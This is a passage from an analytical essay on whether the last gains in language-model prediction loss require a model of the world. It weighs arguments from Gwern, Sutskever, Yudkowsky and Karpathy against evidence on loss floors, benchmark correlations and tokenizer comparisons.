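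Loss also falls less neatly on real tokens than on the puzzles. In the Pythia models, most tokens had almost no loss, and most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. On a few tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, as expected if the smaller models lacked a single quantum. On most, it fell a little at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on many quanta, but acknowledge that learning may instead be gradual. Either way, a drop in loss on one word can come from simultaneous improvements in modeling the topic, the writer and the grammar.

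Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by taking 10,000 tokens and grouping those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways. One group involved continuing a numbered sequence, and most of the others involved predicting one particular token for a consistent reason. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

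These groups came from the smallest Pythia model, and only from tokens that it predicted confidently, so they show what a model learns first. Grouping the tokens on which a very large model improves over a slightly smaller one would show what the larger model learns last. A researcher could then count how many groups depend on a fact, how many on the writer, and how many on neither.

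## Whether the last gains require a model of the world

A long tail of rare facts, skills or styles would each explain why loss falls so slowly in large models. Several well-known writers on AI make a bolder claim about the end of that tail. They argue that a model can't keep getting better at prediction without eventually representing how the world works, because nothing easier is left to learn. In steps, the argument runs:

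1. A predictor can do well on some tokens only if it has learned, or can work out, how things are.
2. Training picks up easier regularities, such as spelling and grammar, first.
3. Late in training, the remaining gains therefore come more and more from tokens that depend on how things are.
4. So a predictor close enough to the floor must have a model of the world.

### Gwern, Sutskever and Yudkowsky

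*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the writer Gwern published after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, gives the fullest argument that the last gains require a model of the world. It describes a model learning to predict text one character at a time. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces the loss to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. By the time the loss has fallen to about 2 bits, the model's sentences have started to make sense.

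The last gains are tiny. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses between "he" and "she" loses 1 bit more than one that has learned that Janelle is a woman's name. Over the sentence's 73 characters, that difference averages 0.014 bits per character. Gwern estimates that keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead reduces the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Human readers would notice such mistakes at once, and Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in loss require the deepest understanding.

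Gwern judged how far models still had to go by comparing their loss with that of people, about 0.7 bits per character. This comparison no longer works, because people predict text worse than quite small models do, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.481 bits per byte on fresh web pages, though this is not the text used for the human figure.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release (transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He described the last page of a detective novel, where the detective is about to name the culprit. Predicting the name requires understanding the plot, the characters and the clues. He called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a more accurate predictor recovers more of the world behind it.

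Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers and write the product followed by the primes, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. Similarly, a scientist can copy the results of an experiment into a paper, but a predictor has to predict them without running the experiment. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. One commenter granted this but objected that the lowest loss a task allows doesn't show how low a particular system's loss will get.

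### What solving a mystery saves

Detective novels also show how little such tokens add to the loss. Suppose the clues single out one of six suspects. A predictor that can't use the clues loses 2.6 bits on the culprit's name. A novel of 100,000 words has about 600,000 characters, so solving the mystery lowers the loss by 0.000004 bits per byte. This is less than a five-thousandth of the gap of 0.024 bits per byte between DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and the best-fitting floor.

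Gwern wondered whether enough text exists for something as subtle as logical reasoning to stand out from the noise. That depends on whether the ability also helps predict other kinds of text. Keeping track of where the suspects were in a detective novel is much like keeping track of people in court reports, football commentary and family gossip, so a model can learn it from millions of other texts. It would have far fewer examples of an ability that helped only on the last pages of detective novels.

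Time is another obstacle. A novelist may spend weeks on a plot, but as Yudkowsky notes, the model has to predict each token of her text in a fixed number of steps. A base model might be able to solve the mystery if it could write out its reasoning first, but still incur the 2.6 bits of loss because it has to predict the name immediately.

### Whether the hardest regularities come last

Gwern's order is plausible for the start of training, when a model learns spelling long before it learns anything about ice cream. The theories in the previous section predict that, later in training, a model learns common things before rare ones. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) explains scaling laws in general this way, attributing them to increasingly rare features in natural data and not to the design of neural networks.

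Rare things aren't always hard to understand. The opening year of a little-known bridge rarely appears in text, but a model only has to memorize it. Some basic facts about the world are also common in text, such as the fact that dead people don't speak, which nearly every story with a death in it illustrates.

Models also seem to improve on easy and hard tokens at the same time, judging by the Pythia measurements of Kim and of Michaud and colleagues, so they don't have to finish learning grammar before they start learning anything else.

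One passage in Gwern's essay counts against the idea that the last gains require the deepest understanding. Gwern suggests that a learner can acquire a separate method for each everyday problem, and that the rarest problems may have too few examples for it to do better than memorize the answers. General methods help with the problems in between, which resemble others without being too similar. If that is right, the gains that require understanding come from moderately rare problems, and the very last gains may come from memorized detail.

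### How close is close enough?

A predictor whose loss equals the entropy gives every token its true probability, so it must have learned everything in the training text that affects those probabilities. Real models never reach that loss, and a loss slightly above the entropy guarantees little about what the model has learned.

The divergence is never negative in any context, so the reducible loss from one kind of token cannot exceed the total. With the best-fitting floor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has about 0.11 bits per token of reducible loss. If missing some piece of understanding adds 5 bits of loss each time it matters, it can matter at no more than one token in 45. The model could still completely lack a piece of understanding that matters less often than that.

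For the loss alone to guarantee that a model had learned something that matters at one token in a million, the reducible loss would have to be about 22,000 times smaller. With the exponent of 0.34 from the original Chinchilla fit, shrinking the size term that much would take about six trillion times as many parameters. Models surely learn many such things much earlier, but step 4 is the claim that they *must* have learned them, and no feasible training run gets close enough to the loss floor to establish that.

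The blogger nostalgebraist raised a related objection in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). nostalgebraist accepts that more computation and data will lower the loss, that the loss might eventually reach the entropy, and that a model which understood every pattern in its training text would have a large fraction of human abilities. The objection is that if most of those abilities come only with the last small reduction in loss, models might need far more computation than anyone can afford before they become noticeably more capable.

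The post also predicts that larger models won't be smart in any way that GPT-3 isn't. This now looks wrong, since in 2023 Sutskever described GPT-4 producing long mathematical derivations that earlier models couldn't. But a failed forecast about one range of model sizes doesn't refute the objection, which applies again to whatever current models still lack.

The floor in step 4 must also be the entropy, not the floor from a scaling-law fit. The fitted floor can include loss on tokens that the context determines but no feasible model can work out, such as the large prime factors in Yudkowsky's example.

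### Karpathy on memorizing the internet

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in July 2024 that language models are so large because training is wasteful and makes them memorize the internet. He compared training to a closed-book exam in which a model must recite arbitrary passages of the web from their first few words. The training text contains demonstrations of thinking, but they are mixed with knowledge, so a model has to absorb both. He expected large models to help rewrite the training data into a better form. A model the size of GPT-2 could then learn to think well from it, though it might know less about subjects such as chemistry.

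One of his examples is that models can recite the hashes of common numbers. A hash is a scrambled string that a fixed procedure computes from an input. Yudkowsky uses hashes to illustrate text that is very hard to predict, because recovering the input from its hash requires breaking the procedure. But if the input is popular, a model can store the pair, as it stores the capital of Burkina Faso. The phrase "has learned, or can work out" in step 1 of the argument covers both cases. Low loss on a token that seems to require reasoning may therefore come from memory, and only tests on new inputs can distinguish memory from reasoning.

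But memory has limits, as Gwern points out for arithmetic. Suppose a model stored the sum of every pair of three-digit numbers. There are 810,000 pairs, and each sum takes about 11 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter the table would fill about 4 million parameters. A table for six-digit numbers would fill about 8 trillion. A procedure that adds digit by digit and carries works for both. Because new sums keep appearing in the training text, a model that has learned the procedure has a lower loss than one that relies on a table.

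Unlike sums, the founding years of obscure institutions can't be worked out by a procedure, so a model can only memorize them. Whether the last gains come from memory or understanding depends on how much of the remaining loss comes from predicting things like sums and how much from things like founding years. Neither Gwern nor Karpathy measured these shares.

Karpathy has since argued that memorized knowledge hinders a model when it faces something unlike its training data, and that researchers should aim for a "cognitive core" without that knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He accepts that a model with less knowledge would need less computation, but doubts that knowledge does any harm or can be cleanly separated from intelligence. He writes that a version of himself who was equally smart in the abstract but knew far less would effectively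 be kind of dumb.

### How a tiny gain can matter

The last gains in loss can be small and still reflect large gains in ability. Suppose an ability matters at one token in 10,000, where the weaker model gives the right token a probability of 1% and the stronger model gives it 90%. The stronger model's loss is 6.5 bits lower on each of those tokens, but its average loss is only 0.00065 bits per token lower, or 0.00014 bits per byte. That is 0.03% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on web pages. On a test made up of only these tokens, the weaker model would score near zero and the stronger one would get nearly everything right.

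An ordinary loss measurement can miss such an ability. If the two models' losses also differ at random by about half a bit on a typical token, the average gain reaches twice its standard error after about 2.4 million tokens, which are easy to obtain. If the ability matters at one token in 100 million, reaching that threshold takes about 240 trillion tokens, more than the training set of any model discussed here. A few dozen questions written to test the ability would reveal it in either case.

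Small gains also add up over a long task. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* considers a process of 1,000 steps in which a model's reliability rises from 99.9% to 99.99% per step. If one error ruins the result and errors are independent, the chance of success rises from 37% to 90%. When each step has only one right token, this improvement requires lowering the average loss by only 0.0013 bits per token.

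### When loss and ability move together

Models with lower loss usually score higher on benchmarks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured loss on recent text, using web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding and mathematics papers for mathematics. In each area, the average score rose almost linearly as loss per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

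This is strong evidence that loss summarizes a model's general quality well, but weaker evidence about the last gains. The models range from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and come from many developers. A better-funded model can have lower loss and better scores for several reasons at once. Huang and colleagues also limited the context to 1,900 tokens, so the study doesn't cover anything that depends on a longer text.

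*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison, across runs with different model sizes and different ways of making limited data go further. Small models get almost no answers right on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or TriviaQA (trivia questions), so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. All the runs fell on a single curve that depended only on their loss on ordinary text. Accuracy on easier tests also followed a single curve.

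*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) aims to test on artificial data an earlier finding that many abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a certain threshold, whatever the model's size.

### When they part

Loss predicts task performance less reliably when two models have very similar losses. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Some models with similar losses performed differently on later tasks, and the setting with the lowest loss didn't always lead to the best performance. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that a new network design called Keel did better on tasks than a standard design that had slightly lower training loss.

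Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed case in *SuperBPE*. Their tokenizer allows a token to span several words, such as "by the way". They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same vocabulary size and amount of computation, one using this tokenizer and the other using a standard one. The SuperBPE model had a slightly higher loss (0.7482 bits per byte against 0.7465) but a higher average score on 30 tasks (43.8% against 39.8%).

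Liu and colleagues suggest that the SuperBPE model is better at the hardest tokens, which tasks tend to test. It made fewer predictions with very high loss than the standard model, and its loss was 0.02 bits per byte lower when they excluded the tokens "the", "of" and "to". They report that an earlier study by a different Liu and colleagues found that models can keep improving on tasks after their overall loss levels off because they get better at a small, difficult part of the text.

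The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The comparison of individual tokens divides each token's loss by the tokenizer's average token length, which is 6.09 bytes for SuperBPE and 4.46 for the standard tokenizer. A loss of 10 bits on a name therefore counts as 1.6 for SuperBPE and 2.2 for the standard model, which by itself makes SuperBPE's high losses look smaller. Excluding the three common words also makes the comparison uneven, because it removes many easy tokens from the standard model's average, while SuperBPE often has the same words inside longer tokens, where they still count.

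The SuperBPE model may mainly have become better at the multiple-choice format. Its average gain was nearly 10 points on the 12 multiple-choice tasks, but only about 0.3 points on the other 18. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60.6% to 61.3%, and its GSM8K score from 6.4% to 6.7%. A model that had learned much more about the world should have improved more on these tasks.

In 2021, nostalgebraist described this problem with benchmarks. A test score depends both on whether a model can do the task and on whether it can infer the task from the prompt. Larger models tend to be better at both, so a rising score can overstate the gain in ability.

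### Facts and reasoning in larger models

Larger models still recall more facts, as Li's test of obscure knowledge showed. But the comparison of DeepSeek's two base models shows that the gain in facts recalled needn't match the reduction in loss.

It is harder to tell how much reasoning benefits from larger runs. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. In Patel's 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that, from what people were saying online, companies now used more computation on this stage than on pretraining. A released model's better results in mathematics therefore don't show what its lower prediction loss contributed. A clean test would compare base models from two large runs, before any reinforcement learning, on recorded facts and on newly written problems.

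By then, Sutskever had become less confident in scale. He told Patel that the supply of training data is finite, and that he didn't believe 100 times more scale would transform everything. He also thought that models generalize dramatically worse than people. These views are consistent with his detective example, which concerns what accurate prediction requires, but they suggest that making models larger is an inefficient way to achieve it.

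### Using a fact without stating it

Even if low loss requires a model of the world, a language model that has one won't necessarily state what it represents. Suppose a doctor in the 1840s keeps a diary of a cholera outbreak, which he blames on bad air. The diary mentions that two streets draw water from a certain pump, and he is about to name which of eight streets has the next case. A predictor that has learned that dirty water spreads cholera can narrow the eight streets to those two, which saves 2 bits, but it should still predict that the doctor will blame bad air.

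In the next sentence, the doctor explains the outbreak. A predictor whose forecast is based on the true cause might assign "water" a probability of 90% and "air" 5%, and lose 4.3 bits when he writes "air". One that has inferred the doctor's theory and assigns "air" 95% loses 0.07 bits. The best predictor uses the true cause for the first sentence and the doctor's mistaken belief for the second.

Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays someone she knows well. She has to work out which mistakes the person would make, but that doesn't mean she makes the same mistakes herself. According to nostalgebraist, much of language modeling is working out which abilities not to show at a given moment, so prompting a base model can badly underestimate what it has learned.

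The post recommends training a model on the task being tested, which removes any doubt about what answer is wanted. It points out that on most of the tasks in OpenAI's own comparison, Google's older BERT-Large did about as well after such training as GPT-3 did from examples in a prompt, even though GPT-3 was 500 times larger. Either GPT-3 had abilities that the prompts didn't bring out, or the extra size had added very little. A later note in the post mentions a method of tuning prompts automatically that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, which suggests that ordinary prompts hadn't brought out everything GPT models could do.

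Sutskever made a similar distinction in 2023. He said that a model learns about the world during pretraining, and that developers use later training to make it truthful and helpful without teaching it new knowledge.

A correct statement isn't proof of a world model either, since a model may have copied "Dirty water spreads cholera" from a textbook without being able to use it. A better test would be to change which streets use the pump in the diary, leave the rest of the text alone, and check whether the model's probabilities for the next street change to match.
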